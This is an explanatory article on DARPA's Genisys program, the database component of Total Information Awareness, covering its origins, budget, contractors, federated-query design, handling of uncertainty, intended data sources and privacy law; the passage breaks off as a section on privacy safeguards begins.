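# Genisys: the Total Information Awareness plan to search many databases as one

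## What Genisys was, how it began and how it ended

Genisys was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative technology research for the Pentagon. DARPA planned it in 2002, after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It was meant to let counterterrorism analysts query many separate databases as if they were one, and to invent a new way to store information that existing databases handled badly. Genisys was the database layer of a larger program, Total Information Awareness (TIA). Congress stopped funding TIA in September 2003, when Genisys was one year into its five-year schedule.

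A database stores facts in a fixed, labelled form so that a computer can find and compare them. A query is a question written in a formal language that the database software can answer, such as which passengers flew out of Boston on a given day. A schema defines which tables and fields a database has and how they connect. An airline's schema might have one table of passengers and another of flights, joined by ticket number. A transaction record is a record of something a person did, such as a purchase, a flight booking or a phone call. Since every organization designs its own schema and picks its own labels, a query that works on an airline's database will fail on a bank's. An analyst who wants to know whether a certain passenger also received money from abroad has to learn both schemas, write two queries and match the results, which is the work DARPA wanted software to do.

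Lieutenant Colonel Douglas Dyer, the Air Force computer scientist who managed the program, blamed the age of the technology. In *Genisys*, a talk at DARPA's August 2002 conference in Anaheim, California, he pointed out that relational databases, which keep data in linked tables, date from the mid-1970s, when processors were slow and disks tiny. Engineers at the time gave up flexibility to save computing time and storage space. A designer had to settle the schema before any data went in, and changing it later meant rewriting the programs that used the database.

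### The office and its programs

DARPA created the Information Awareness Office (IAO) in January 2002 to bring its counterterrorism software research under one director, John Poindexter, a retired vice admiral and former national security adviser to President Reagan. National Journal (2006) reported that Poindexter and a close friend, Brian Sharkey, had taken the idea for Total Information Awareness (TIA) to defense officials shortly after the September 11 attacks. The office took over several existing programs and started new ones. TIA was to combine their products into a working prototype for intelligence agencies to try. In May 2003 DARPA renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness. According to DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), the old name had led some people to think that the system would compile dossiers on US citizens.

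Public accounts of TIA's cost differed because the name could mean either all the research efforts under the IAO or only the much smaller integration work. In March 2003 the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* counted sixteen efforts under the IAO, for which DARPA had requested $137.5 million that fiscal year. Only $10 million of this was for the integration work.

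The plan for TIA rested largely on the premise that people who plan an attack would leave "signatures" in the mass of transaction records, because they have to buy things, travel and communicate, as Poindexter (2002) argued in *Overview of the Information Awareness Office*. The National Academies' *The Total/Terrorist Information Awareness Program* gives September 11 as the driving example. The hijackers had taken flying lessons, bought one-way tickets late and with cash, and received deposits from abroad. None of these acts was unlawful, and no one connected them until after the attacks.

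At the Anaheim conference, Dyer used an older example, the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway by the cult Aum Shinrikyo. Its members had tried to buy chemical munitions, stockpiled chemicals, tested sarin on sheep in Australia and used it against three judges months before the subway attack. Different organizations held pieces of this history, and Dyer claimed that the pieces together contained a pattern someone could have recognized in time. The case shows that traces existed. It is weaker evidence that a better database would have helped, because the police made no arrests even after neighbors reported noxious leaks near the cult's plant, as Dyer also recounted.

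Genisys was to supply the data for this kind of search, and other IAO programs were to do most of the searching. Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery (EELD) was to extract relationships between people, places and things from written reports, then look for suspicious patterns among them. Scalable Social Network Analysis, which DARPA meant to start in fiscal 2004, was to distinguish terrorist cells from ordinary groups by how their members interacted. Two language programs were to translate foreign text and transcribe speech. Dyer expected the Genisys data stores, which DARPA called repositories, to supply data to these tools and store what they produced.

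The division between supplying data and searching it was less clear in practice than in the formal structure. Poindexter told the same conference that Genisys would also investigate how to detect foreign terrorist activity in transaction records, using a database of invented transactions. The Congressional Research Service called Genisys "a comprehensive data mining effort", a description that fits the TIA system as a whole better than it fits the database program. Still, Genisys was meant to expand the data that pattern-searching programs could reach.

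### From call for proposals to contracts

DARPA began looking for contractors on March 21, 2002, when it issued Broad Agency Announcement (BAA) 02-08, a call for proposals that stayed open for a year. Much of what the public knows about the bidding comes from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit that sued the Defense Department for the documents. In an analysis of the first batch, EPIC (2003) identified Dyer as the author of the call. Dyer had come to DARPA from the Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York, where early elements of TIA were already in development.

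The call had three topics. The first, which became Genisys, was technology for "ultra-large all-source information repositories" and ways to protect privacy in them. The second was software to help teams of analysts think through complex problems. The third was the prototype that would combine everything. DARPA told bidders that most awards would be between $200,000 and $1 million a year, and it excluded research that promised only gradual improvement on existing practice. The batch EPIC received contained 180 letters to bidders, 26 of them approvals.

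By the Anaheim conference in early August, DARPA had made a first round of selections and was drawing up contracts. Poindexter introduced Genisys there as a program that Dyer "is starting". Dyer acknowledged that the program had goals but no tested designs. There was still room for new bidders.

Genisys had two main contractors. AlphaTech led the database research, with Oracle as its subcontractor, and the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), formerly part of Xerox, took on the privacy research. DARPA named all three in the May 2003 report. PARC had a 42-month, $3.5 million contract through the Air Force Research Laboratory, according to InternetNews' *DARPA Funds TIA Privacy Study*.

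The value of AlphaTech's contract is harder to establish. EPIC's *Approved Contractors for BAA-02-08* lists an award to the company of $4,774,046, dated November 21, 2002, but AlphaTech had won approval for two projects. One was Extensible Probabilistic Repository Technology (control number 1.01), and the other was Polestar (2.05), a tool for forming and explaining policy through stories and arguments. EPIC inferred that the first digit of a control number marks the topic of the call, which would make the repository project the Genisys one. The award papers gave no project title, however, so EPIC could not tell which project the money was for, and it may not have been for Genisys.

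### The budget and the starting date

The planned budget is better documented. In May 2003 DARPA gave Congress the figures below, in millions of dollars, which list privacy research as a separate program. All three programs were to finish in fiscal 2007.

| Program | Fiscal 2003 | Fiscal 2004 | Fiscal 2005 | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genisys | 6.964 | 7.241 | 8.588 | 22.793 |
| Genisys Privacy Protection | 3.921 | 3.982 | 5.900 | 13.803 |
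| TIA integration | 9.233 | 20.000 | 24.519 | 53.752 |

These were planned amounts, and Congress stopped the program before it could receive the second year's money. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) gives the same totals, rounded, for the two Genisys programs and labels them projected funding.

DARPA's documents give different start dates for Genisys. An early program page, DARPA's *Genisys*, describes it as a new start for fiscal 2002, with prototypes to be built and field-tested in at least one intelligence organization that year. The May 2003 report shows no money for 2002 and puts the start in fiscal 2003. Budget figures compiled by the Congressional Research Service in March 2003 support the later date, with nothing for Genisys in fiscal 2001 or 2002 and a request for $11.0 million in 2003. That request probably covered the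 privacy research too, since the two 2003 figures in the table add up to $10.9 million.

The federal fiscal year explains most of the conflict. Fiscal 2003 began on October 1, 2002, so DARPA planned and advertised Genisys in fiscal 2002, when it issued the call for proposals and gave the conference talks, and paid for it in fiscal 2003, when it made the AlphaTech award in November. It is very unlikely that any of the prototypes mentioned on the early page reached an intelligence organization by the end of September 2002, because Dyer admitted that August that no tested designs existed.

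### How Congress ended it

Public controversy over TIA broke out in late 2002, mainly over privacy. Congress first responded in February 2003, when it passed a spending law, Public Law 108-7, with an amendment by Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon. The amendment gave the Secretary of Defense, the Attorney General and the Director of Central Intelligence until May 20 to deliver a detailed report on TIA. If they didn't deliver it, funding would stop unless the president certified that a report was impracticable and that ending the research would endanger national security. The Pentagon also needed specific approval from Congress before deploying any part of TIA or handing it to another agency, except for military operations abroad and foreign intelligence work against people who were not US persons.

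The Congressional Research Service found in March 2003 that the work was continuing under this law and that DARPA had already committed $7.4 million of the year's $10 million for integration. DARPA then met the law's deadline with the report of May 20. The Department of Defense Inspector General later overstated the law's effect by saying it had stopped all TIA funding until DARPA could prove that the program respected privacy.

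The report delayed the program's end by only a few months. In July the Pentagon cancelled another IAO project, FutureMAP, which was to use a betting market to predict events. Wyden said the discovery of this "gambling Web site" was one more reason to push for an end to TIA, according to Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003). Poindexter resigned in August. The Senate passed the fiscal 2004 defense appropriations bill 95 to 0 on September 25, a day after the House, and it became law on September 30.

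Section 8131 of that act forbade spending on TIA under either of its names, on any successor program, and on "the individual components of such Program" that DARPA had developed, wording that covers Genisys. In the explanatory statement that accompanied the bill, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), House and Senate negotiators ordered DARPA to close the IAO immediately. They left Genisys off the list of IAO projects that could continue at DARPA, which included only early warning of biological attack, two wargaming programs, and the speech and translation work.

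Under the same section, the ban did not apply to "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence on terrorism. A classified annex to the act described these tools, and the intelligence budget paid for them. Agencies could use them only in military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens. The public text does not show whether the annex included any database research. Fox News' *Pentagon Terror Surveillance Project Sharply Trimmed* reported at the time that it was unclear whether the scanning of personal records in large databases had moved elsewhere in secret. A Senate aide said that secrecy rules prevented any account of which programs had moved.

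### What moved elsewhere

Some of Poindexter's programs survived. People with direct knowledge of the contracts told the Associated Press that these included some of the eighteen EELD projects (Sniffen, 2004, *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies*). Two years later National Journal traced two larger pieces to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), an office at National Security Agency headquarters that sponsored research for the intelligence services. The TIA prototype system, which the consulting firm Hicks & Associates was building under a $19 million contract, was renamed Basketball. Genoa II, a set of tools to help analysts and policymakers anticipate attacks, became Topsail. Basketball had funding until at least September 2004. By February 2006 Topsail was facing cancellation for lack of money.

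Neither National Journal nor Sniffen names Genisys. It is doubtful that any part of it was transferred with the prototype, although the prototype was supposed to incorporate the other programs' products. DARPA had built the first version from commercial and government software and from tools belonging to Genoa, EELD and a translation program. It did not plan to try out Genisys components in TIA experiments until fiscal 2004, which began the day after the ban became law. ARDA could have taken up the database research separately, but no source reports that it did.

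PARC worked on the privacy half of the program, a device to stand between analysts and the data, until the funding stopped, according to the National Academies. There is no record of what happened to AlphaTech and Oracle's database work after September 2003.

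## How many databases were to be queried as one

AlphaTech and Oracle were to develop what DARPA called a virtually centralized database, which would let an analyst query many separate databases as though they were one. The records would stay on the computers of the organizations that held them. Software between the analyst and those computers would find the right sources, translate the question for each one and combine the answers.

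Two ways to search across databases were already common. A data warehouse copies everything into a single store with a single schema. Queries run quickly, but the copies go out of date between updates, and someone has to fit every source to the common schema before loading it. A federated database leaves its member databases where they are and lets users query them together. In a simple federation, the user still has to know what each member contains and how it is organized. A virtually centralized database is a federation that hides those details.

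### What Dyer wanted to replace

Dyer complained in August 2002 that relational databases were rigid and that their designers made up the names of tables and fields as they went along, so newcomers had trouble interpreting them. Most information never reached a database. Algorithms need structured data, meaning variables with values, such as a field for arrival dates. Dyer guessed that less than 1 percent of the valuable data on a listener's own computer was in that form. The rest was text, sound and images that only people could interpret.

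Dyer set three goals for Genisys: to integrate old databases, restructuring them where that helped; to make it easy to create new databases and attach new feeds of information automatically; and to replace the relational database with a new kind of store called the repository. Only the first goal fits the idea of querying many databases as one, and the rest of the program was about holding more information. Dyer told the conference that intelligence agencies "aren't tapped into" the systems that record terrorists' preparations, and that they would have to build and fill new databases.

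DARPA had outlined the repository in its call for proposals that March, BAA 02-08. In the passages that EPIC quotes, DARPA said it used the word "database" only "for lack of a more descriptive term". It wanted an extremely large store for all kinds of media, free of the limits of commercial products. According to a longer extract posted on the Doug Engelbart Institute's website, the store had to accept continuous updates, detect changes and start automated procedures in response. Both people and algorithms had to be able to interpret its contents, and users had to be able to restructure it cheaply as new sources appeared. DARPA also wanted software that could translate complex questions in English into the query language of each database. Its measures of success included how much information the store could cover, how well it could be filled automatically, and how complete, correct and timely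 the contents were.

By August, Dyer had turned some of this into design goals. Programs that used a repository would not refer to particular tables or need to know where the data was physically stored. On the program's early web page, Dyer added that the repository would need no data model in advance, would keep important data indefinitely, and would store each item with its time and place to help resolve uncertainty. Time and place matter because reports that put the same man in Hamburg and in Karachi conflict only if they concern the same day.

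Dyer admitted that the list was long and that some goals might have to give way to others, with scale and ease of use taking priority. Even without a schema set in advance, someone still has to decide what the data means, and in a repository much of that work would move from when the data is loaded to when it is queried.

### Connecting the databases that already existed

Dyer reviewed three established methods of integration. The simplest is to write a custom interface for each database an application needs. With 10 applications and 10 databases, programmers could need to write up to 100 interfaces. If both numbers double, the maximum rises to 400, which is the quadratic growth Dyer warned about.

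A query mediator avoids most of this. It is a software agent (a program that carries out tasks for its user) that translates an application's query into queries the different databases accept. If each application and each database connects once to a common layer of such software, 10 of each need about 20 connections, and 20 of each need about 40. Dyer thought this helped only "somewhat", because the complexity often just moved into the agent. These counts leave out a lot of work, since someone still has to define for the common layer what every field in every database means, which codes it uses and how the tables join.

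Engineers can also redesign the databases by hand so that they fit together, and then rewrite the interfaces. Dyer thought this was sometimes worthwhile for mature systems, but it was the most expensive method.

None of these methods solved the problem of names, since designers followed no shared convention for them. Dyer's alternative began with domain ontologies, which are agreed lists of the things in some area and the relations between them, for example that a person holds a passport and that a country issues it. Designers could then base a naming convention on these ontologies. A crawler, like those that index the web, would discover an old database's schema, and other tools would help people map it to the new one. One agency's "DOB" field and another's "birth_dt" would both map to the same agreed term for date of birth. Dyer also hoped for a query language simpler than SQL, the standard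 language of relational databases, and perhaps for tools that would translate interfaces automatically.

Dyer believed that this approach would make integration cheap, but the August talk included no test of it. A crawler can find a field called "date" without showing whether it holds the booking date or the flight date. The careless naming that Dyer complained about would therefore have made the crawler's results harder to use. Agencies would also have had to agree on the ontology, and an immigration service and an intelligence agency may define a word like "associate" differently. Dyer seems to have expected people to keep doing some of the work, since the mapping tools were meant to help them rather than replace them.

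### One query, step by step

DARPA told Congress in May 2003 that before analysts could learn an unfamiliar database's schema, they had to know that the database existed and get permission from an administrator, who usually granted it by hand. With mediation, software agents were to keep track of sources and schemas for the analysts and work out the most efficient way to run each query.

For example, an analyst might want to know which of the past year's visa applicants have received money from a company suspected of financing terrorism. One agency might hold the visa applications and another the records of suspicious transfers.

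1. The software looks up visa applications and payments in its catalog and finds the two databases that contain them.
2. It checks whether the analyst's role gives access to both.
3. It translates the question into one query for each database, using the field names and codes that each requires.
4. It fetches the transfers first, because the company has paid only 40 people, and then searches the visa records for those 40. Starting with the visa records would mean fetching millions of applications.
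5. It compares names. The transfer record has a Yusuf Karim, born in 1971, and the visa record has a Youssef Kareem, born on March 4, 1971. The software has to estimate whether they are the same man.
6. It combines the matches into one list and shows the analyst which database each fact came from.

The analyst asks one question and never sees either schema. But if a third database has relevant records that the analyst has no permission to use, an empty list could mean either that no such person exists or that the records were out of reach. The analyst could not tell which unless the software reported what it had skipped. Queries may also fail or return the wrong field if the visa agency changes its schema, until someone corrects the mapping.

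### Storing uncertainty

Dyer thought existing databases were bad at handling information like the doubtful match between Karim and Kareem. An ordinary database would typically store them as the same man or as different men, with no standard way to record how likely the match is. In its call for proposals, DARPA gave another reason to record uncertainty, which was that terrorists hide their activities and plant false information.

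In 2003, DARPA described a method of storing probability bounds, the lowest and highest probability that a fact is true. AlphaTech and Oracle were to build a "probabilistic database engine" to work with these bounds. A range represents the uncertainty better than a single figure when nobody has enough evidence to choose between, say, 0.6 and 0.8.

The following calculation illustrates the idea but is not DARPA's algorithm. Suppose the probability that Karim and Kareem are the same man is between 0.6 and 0.8, and the probability that the payment came from the suspected company is between 0.7 and 0.9. The analyst wants to know how likely it is that both are true, but does not know whether the two depend on each other.

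- The upper bound is 0.8, because two facts together cannot be more probable than the less probable of them.
- The lower bound is 0.6 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.3. The two lowest probabilities add up to 1.3, and since the total cannot exceed 1, the cases in which each fact is true must overlap by at least 0.3.

The probability that both facts hold is therefore between 0.3 and 0.8. If the analyst knew that the facts were independent, multiplying the bounds would narrow the range to between 0.42 and 0.72. But independence is a risky assumption in intelligence work, where two reports may come from the same informant and be wrong together. Database researchers had studied this problem before Genisys began. *ProbView*, a 1997 paper by Lakshmanan, Leone and colleagues, pointed out that the right way to combine probabilities depends on what is known about how the events are connected. Earlier systems had used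 one fixed assumption, such as independence.

Cautious bounds soon become too wide to be useful as facts are combined. If the analyst adds a third fact with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, the probability that all three are true could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. A suspected plot would normally involve many more facts, so a working system would have needed information about how they depended on each other. DARPA expected the work on uncertainty to make analysis "faster and more certain", but probability bounds alone would have shown analysts how uncertain a conclusion was without making it more certain.

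### From a "grand database" to a federation

In March 2002 DARPA asked bidders for ways to treat existing databases as "a virtual, centralized, grand database", as EPIC quotes the call. DARPA wrote in the same call that the new store would most likely be distributed. In May 2003 it told Congress that analysts would use the databases "as a federation" and that it would not create a new "megadatabase". The two descriptions are closer than they sound, because DARPA had planned from the start to link existing databases in place.

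The larger change was in how much DARPA said about building new databases. On the 2002 web page, Dyer wanted a "full-coverage database" with all information relevant to identifying foreign terrorists and their supporters, activities, targets and plans. That November, Robert Popp, the IAO's deputy director, still described Genisys as a search for new ways to design ultralarge repositories, and said it would need to "reinvent the database", according to Route Fifty's *DARPA's goal is 'total information awareness'* (2002).

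The office's list of desired technologies also changed. The version in KMWorld's *Information awareness*, apparently from late 2002, includes "large, distributed repositories with dynamic schemas". DARPA's *Fact File* (2003), published that August, omits that entry and includes "methods for virtually linking databases of various intelligence agencies".

In its May 2003 report to Congress, however, DARPA still listed technology for "very large databases" about all potential terrorists and possible supporters as a future goal. It also denied that it was planning "a grand database of all U.S. transactions" and suggested that people had misinterpreted its early presentations. That denial applied to a complete record of Americans' transactions and did not rule out a large new database about terrorism.

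Some of the confusion came from DARPA's own descriptions. *Data Debate* (Foley, 2003), a March 2003 article in the trade magazine InformationWeek, described the goal as a huge database that automated processes would fill from existing ones, with a crawler to help move the data. Dyer had proposed the crawler only to discover schemas, but had also spoken of "autopopulating large information repositories" from many sources, so Foley had good reason to expect a new central store.

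DARPA's view of mediation changed too. In August 2002 Dyer had presented mediators as an existing method with a known weakness, but by May 2003 mediation was the contractors' main technique. DARPA's description of it confirmed Dyer's point that the complexity would move, with the definitions, structures and joins all going into the software agents. The choice may still have been reasonable, because engineers would have to encode each database's details only once for every analyst to benefit. Agencies could also keep their databases unchanged, which manual re-engineering would not allow.

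It is hard to tell how much of the engineering changed and how much only the description did. Public controversy broke out in the time between the two accounts, which gave DARPA a clear motive to stress the federation. AlphaTech's project, which DARPA approved in 2002, had "probabilistic repository" in its title, so the probabilistic engine in the 2003 plan was probably part of the original proposal. That would mean the engineering changed less than the description did.

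### The schedule and what was built

DARPA planned the database work in four phases, each ending in the last quarter of a fiscal year. The program was to deliver usable pieces every year, and the results of TIA experiments would guide the next round of development.

| Phase | Planned result | Due |
|---|---|---|
| I | An abstract schema | July–September 2003 |
| II | Technology to represent uncertainty in the database | July–September 2004 |
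| III | Virtually centralized databases "with no practical size limit" | July–September 2005 |
| IV | Better performance and transfer to users | July–September 2007 |

The abstract schema was probably a common description to which engineers could map the schemas of individual databases. It was the only milestone due before the funding ban, which became law on the last day of the first phase. There is no public evidence that the contractors finished it. In August 2003 DARPA described the year's work as "developing concepts" for a "virtual distributed database architecture", which suggests that it had no working system weeks before the ban.

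TIA's early prototype did not depend on Genisys. *Total Information Awareness Program (TIA) System Description Document (SDD)* (Mack, Bebee and colleagues, July 2002) cataloged the prototype's components and had no entry for Genisys. The TIA team had already held an experiment, called Mistral, that May.

The most concrete product connected with Genisys was a set of synthetic data, which DARPA researchers finished in February 2003, according to Foley. A small research effort related to the program used software agents to simulate ordinary people, people with unusual but harmless habits, and terrorists. By May, DARPA reported about 10 million imaginary people, who were generating billions of transactions as they called each other, traveled and bought things. A "red team" of terrorism experts planned attacks on the United States and worked out which transactions the attacks would require. DARPA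 added these to the data, and university and commercial researchers tried to find them.

These experiments tested the search for patterns, so they could not show whether mediation would work across real agencies' databases. Early results were not encouraging even for pattern searching. Foley reported that Dyer told a data privacy conference the tests so far had produced "a large number of false positives". In its report to Congress, DARPA accepted that there would be "no reason to proceed" if its methods could not find terrorists even in simulated data.

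## Which records Genisys would have reached

DARPA did not name the databases Genisys was to connect, either in its August 2002 conference talks or in its May 2003 report to Congress. Officials instead described kinds of records, and their answers varied. Much of the confusion came from mixing up the data researchers used in tests, the data government agencies already held, and privately held data that the research might one day give the government a reason to seek.

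### Why transactions mattered

Poindexter compared searching transaction records for attackers' traces to finding submarines "in an ocean of noise". The records were to supplement conventional intelligence, which works best when an agency already knows whom to watch. But a terrorist's plane ticket looks like anyone else's. Poindexter acknowledged this weakness, telling the conference that one of the problems was "to know which dots to connect".

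Besides purchases, Dyer wanted to compile evidence of messages, travel itineraries, the ownership of facilities, and relationships that analysts could infer before an attack. In the Tokyo sarin case, the cult's purchases of equipment and chemicals would have appeared in the sellers' records. But a search of commercial transactions would have missed the dead sheep in Australia, the neighbors' complaints, and the radio broadcasts in which the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, made his intentions clear. Some of this evidence pointed to the cult more directly than an order for chemicals did.

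### The records officials named

At the August conference, Poindexter showed a slide of transaction categories that was "meant to be inclusive", but the published text of the talk does not list the categories. In *Total Information Compliance* (2003), the American Civil Liberties Union called DARPA's list of categories extensive.

Pete Aldridge, the under secretary of defense responsible for acquisition and technology, gave a more specific list at a press briefing on November 20, 2002. The journalist Declan McCullagh (2002) published the exchange in *Transcript of Pentagon briefing on Poindexter's "TIA" program*. Aldridge named passports, visas, work permits, driver's licenses, credit cards, airline tickets, rental cars, and purchases of guns and chemicals. TIA was to look for connections between these and events such as arrests. Governments issue the first four, but private companies create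 most of the other records. A DARPA description quoted by the National Academies gives a similar list, without credit cards or guns, as "initial thoughts".

A reporter then asked whether every credit card payment, banking transaction, doctor's visit and prescription would become part of the database. "Hypothetically they would," Aldridge replied, adding that the Privacy Act would protect personal information such as bank accounts. He gave a similar answer about telephone calls. He also agreed that TIA needed fast translation because it might draw on other countries' databases.

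EPIC's *Total "Terrorism" Information Awareness (TIA)* later listed the intended sources as financial, medical, communication and travel records. The evidence for medical records is weaker than for travel records, since Aldridge was agreeing to a reporter's hypothetical, but Dyer's talk offers some support. To illustrate how a repository could show different users different data, Dyer imagined the federal disease-control agency retrieving recent medical statistics that others could not see.

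### Test data, government data and private data

Officials' statements about the three kinds of data are easier to compare side by side.

| Data | Statements in 2002 | Statements in May 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Used in tests | Mack and colleagues planned experiments with real data; Poindexter promised synthetic transactions | DARPA reported using intelligence that agencies lawfully held, and synthetic data |
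| Held by government | Poindexter wanted to treat databases worldwide as one | DARPA described linking the databases of counterterrorism agencies |
| Held privately | Aldridge listed credit card, airline and car rental records | DARPA was studying whether data outside government databases would help |

There were two sets of tests, so the statements about test data conflict less than they seem to. In one, DARPA had nine military and intelligence organizations, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, try the TIA prototype on intelligence they already had. Analysts used it, for instance, to look for relationships in data from detainees captured in Afghanistan. In the other, researchers tested individual components on synthetic data or on data legally available to foreign intelligence agencies. Aldridge had blurred the two at the briefing, saying first that the experiment would use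 no detailed real information, then that it used "some real data", though he could not say what kind.

Genisys had no part in the tests on real intelligence. Of the search and analysis tools that had raised privacy concerns, DARPA was using only those from EELD, the program for finding links in written reports, and was using them only on foreign intelligence.

In its *Review of May 20 Report on Total Information Awareness* (2003), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that TIA as a whole was already being tested on real data about Americans. It cited a TIA directive on information about US persons, under which DARPA staff and contractors "analyze real data with various tools to examine real problems". The passage proves that the data was real but not that it included Americans. The directive's existence suggests that DARPA expected it to include some,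 and foreign intelligence files can lawfully contain information about them. Even if EFF was right, the data came from intelligence files, not shops or banks.

Government databases were the most clearly stated target for Genisys in 2003. DARPA wanted counterterrorism agencies to share what they knew, and it tested the TIA network on the premise that "the Government already possesses the data to counter terrorist threats effectively". In *Statement by Dr. Tony Tether* (2003), DARPA's director told a House subcommittee that the agency did not own or collect intelligence or law enforcement databases, and that other agencies would decide whether to use its tools.

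Even if Genisys had been limited to government databases, it could still have reached some records of private transactions. For example, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network gives agencies access to several categories of privately held financial information, so a search that included the network could have returned records that originated in a bank.

Officials were least consistent about private databases. At the same House hearing on May 6, 2003, Tether denied that TIA planned to use private companies' transaction data. "I don't think we've ever said that," he said, according to the ACLU, which contrasted the denial with DARPA's list of categories. Tether's written statement that day also casts doubt on his denial. As an example of a useful query, he asked whether any foreign visitors were staying in cities, buying large amounts of fertilizer and renting trucks. The government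 might know who had entered the country, but hotels, farm suppliers and rental companies would normally hold the other records.

Tether distinguished between queries that start from a known suspect and queries that start from a pattern of activity. An analyst investigating a suspect could ask a rental company about one customer, but software looking for an unknown person who fits a pattern has to check every customer's records.

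Two weeks after the hearing, DARPA told Congress that it was testing whether adding "transaction data not already in government databases" to the government's own data would be "highly beneficial". If the research succeeded, officials would evaluate the legal and policy implications. DARPA also warned that installing government software on privately owned databases could raise a significant privacy concern. That concern would arise only if agencies meant to search such databases.

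DARPA had no known access to private databases for Genisys, and it denied any plan for a database of all US transactions. But it was paying for research into whether private data would be worth having. Tether's denial was a defensible description of what DARPA was doing in May 2003, though it was misleading about where the research could lead.

### The Acxiom e-mail

A year earlier, the manager of Genisys had discussed commercial data much more openly. On May 21, 2002, a DARPA employee e-mailed Poindexter and Popp, the office's deputy director, about Acxiom, a company that collects and sells consumer data. EPIC (2004) obtained the e-mail under the Freedom of Information Act, and Defense Tech's *Acxiom & "TIA"* identified the writer as Dyer.

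Dyer described Acxiom as the country's largest commercial data warehouse company, with revenue of about $1 billion a year and customers such as Citibank and Walmart. He said it did not advertise and had attracted less criticism over privacy than its competitors. According to Dyer, Jennifer Barrett, Acxiom's chief privacy officer, thought that people would object to "Big Brother, wide-coverage databases" but would accept the use of relevant data for an agreed purpose. She advised DARPA to start with the goal of tracking terrorists and then work out which data it needed. Dyer wrote that her advice had already shaped his thinking.

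The e-mail then went beyond narrow, purpose-limited searches. Dyer thought the United States might ultimately need "huge databases of commercial transactions" covering the world or certain areas outside the country, and that Acxiom could build one. Foreign governments might cooperate because the information would also be economically useful to them. Popp replied by asking what it would cost for Acxiom to join the "TIA critical experiment". He also wanted the company to help the research organization Rand identify all the relevant databases.

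The e-mail is strong evidence that DARPA considered a commercial supplier, and that Dyer was considering both a very large new database and links between existing ones. It is weaker evidence of a plan to collect Americans' purchases, because one of the two options was limited to areas outside the United States. Neither EPIC nor Defense Tech reported that DARPA hired Acxiom or received data from it.

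Barrett's advice resembles the method Tether later defended in Congress, which was to imagine an attack first and then ask which records would reveal it. DARPA did not necessarily get the method from Acxiom, since Dyer's e-mail already mentioned "templates and models of terrorists" as a good place to start, and military planners had long used scenarios.

### Testing the premise on imaginary people

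DARPA used the synthetic-data experiment to find out whether private transactions would be useful before anyone asked for them. The data included the everyday transactions of 10 million imaginary people, the red team's simulated attacks, and innocent patterns that looked suspicious. The innocent patterns made the test harder because software that only looked for unusual behavior would flag them too.

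The red team wrote its part of the data by hand to make it "rational, innovative, and devious", and was to devise more sophisticated attacks as the software improved. DARPA had accepted that failure on this data would be a reason to stop. But success would not have proved that the methods worked on real records, since real terrorists might behave differently from the ones the red team invented, and real records contain errors that a simulation may leave out.

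A calculation with invented error rates shows how demanding the test was. Suppose that 100 of the 10 million people are terrorists, and that the software finds 90 of them but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. Its list would contain 90 terrorists and about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1 in 100 people on it would be terrorists.

Tether expected analysts to deal with this by searching in stages, as a navy confirms a possible submarine with other sensors before attacking it. If a second check found 90 percent of the remaining terrorists and kept 1 in 100 of the innocent people, the list would shrink to 81 terrorists and about 100 innocent people, which investigators could manage. But this works only if the second check uses independent evidence. Looking again at the same plane tickets would mostly repeat the first mistakes, so the system would also have to reach other kinds of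 records, such as phone calls or bank transfers.

In May 2003 DARPA said it was "just beginning these tests" and had no results to report. This seems to conflict with the many false positives that Dyer had described at a conference by March, although he may have been talking about informal trials. In 2008 the National Academies found that no results from TIA's evaluations had been made public, but could not rule out secret testing. The claim that private transaction data would reveal terrorist plans therefore remained publicly unproven.

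### How the law treated different records

US privacy law in 2003 depended largely on what kind of record the government wanted and who held it. The laws that DARPA listed for Congress included these:

| Records | Law |
|---|---|
| Federal agencies' files on individuals | Privacy Act |
| Bank records | Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 |
| Credit reports | Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 |
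| Medical records | Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 |
| Phone companies' customer records | Telecommunications Act of 1996 |
| Student records | Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 |
| State driver records | Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 |
| Video rentals | Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 |

Most of these laws let the government obtain records through a set procedure, such as a warrant, a subpoena or a court order, and few banned access outright. EPIC explained that bank customers, for example, were usually entitled to notice and a chance to object before the bank gave their records to federal law enforcement. No such rule applied to many other businesses. EPIC traced this gap to a 1970s Supreme Court decision that recognized no privacy right in information held by third parties.

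These differences would have affected Tether's truck-bomb query. None of the laws on DARPA's list deals specifically with hotels, farm suppliers or truck rentals. If the buyer had paid for the fertilizer by credit card, the financial privacy law would have protected the bank's record of the payment but not the shop's record of the same sale. A single query of many databases could therefore have required several legal procedures, some too slow for a system meant to answer quickly.

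DARPA acknowledged that existing law might "completely preclude" using TIA's tools on some data, either directly or because compliance would be impractical. It proposed no changes to the law. Each agency would have to review whether its plans were legal before using the tools, and the tools would have to be precise enough to return only what a limited query allowed. EFF doubted that this offered much protection, since Congress could loosen the law. It noted that DARPA had even listed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance powers after September 11, among the laws that might constrain TIA.

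Agencies could also avoid many of the procedures by buying data or asking for it. The ACLU argued that purchases and voluntary disclosure would give the government access to nearly all transaction records. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, saw few legal limits on government access to commercial databases, according to In These Times. The magazine cited a 2002 survey in which 41 percent of businesses were willing to share information.

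One such disclosure came to light in 2003. Computerwoche reported that Acxiom had supplied records of millions of airline passengers to an Alabama company working on an antiterrorism study for the Defense Department. JetBlue, one of the airlines involved, apologized for breaking its own rules on customer information.

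## Privacy objections and the safeguards offered in reply

Critics feared that TIA would give the government a file on every American. Defenders answered that no such file would exist. Laid out in steps, their argument was:

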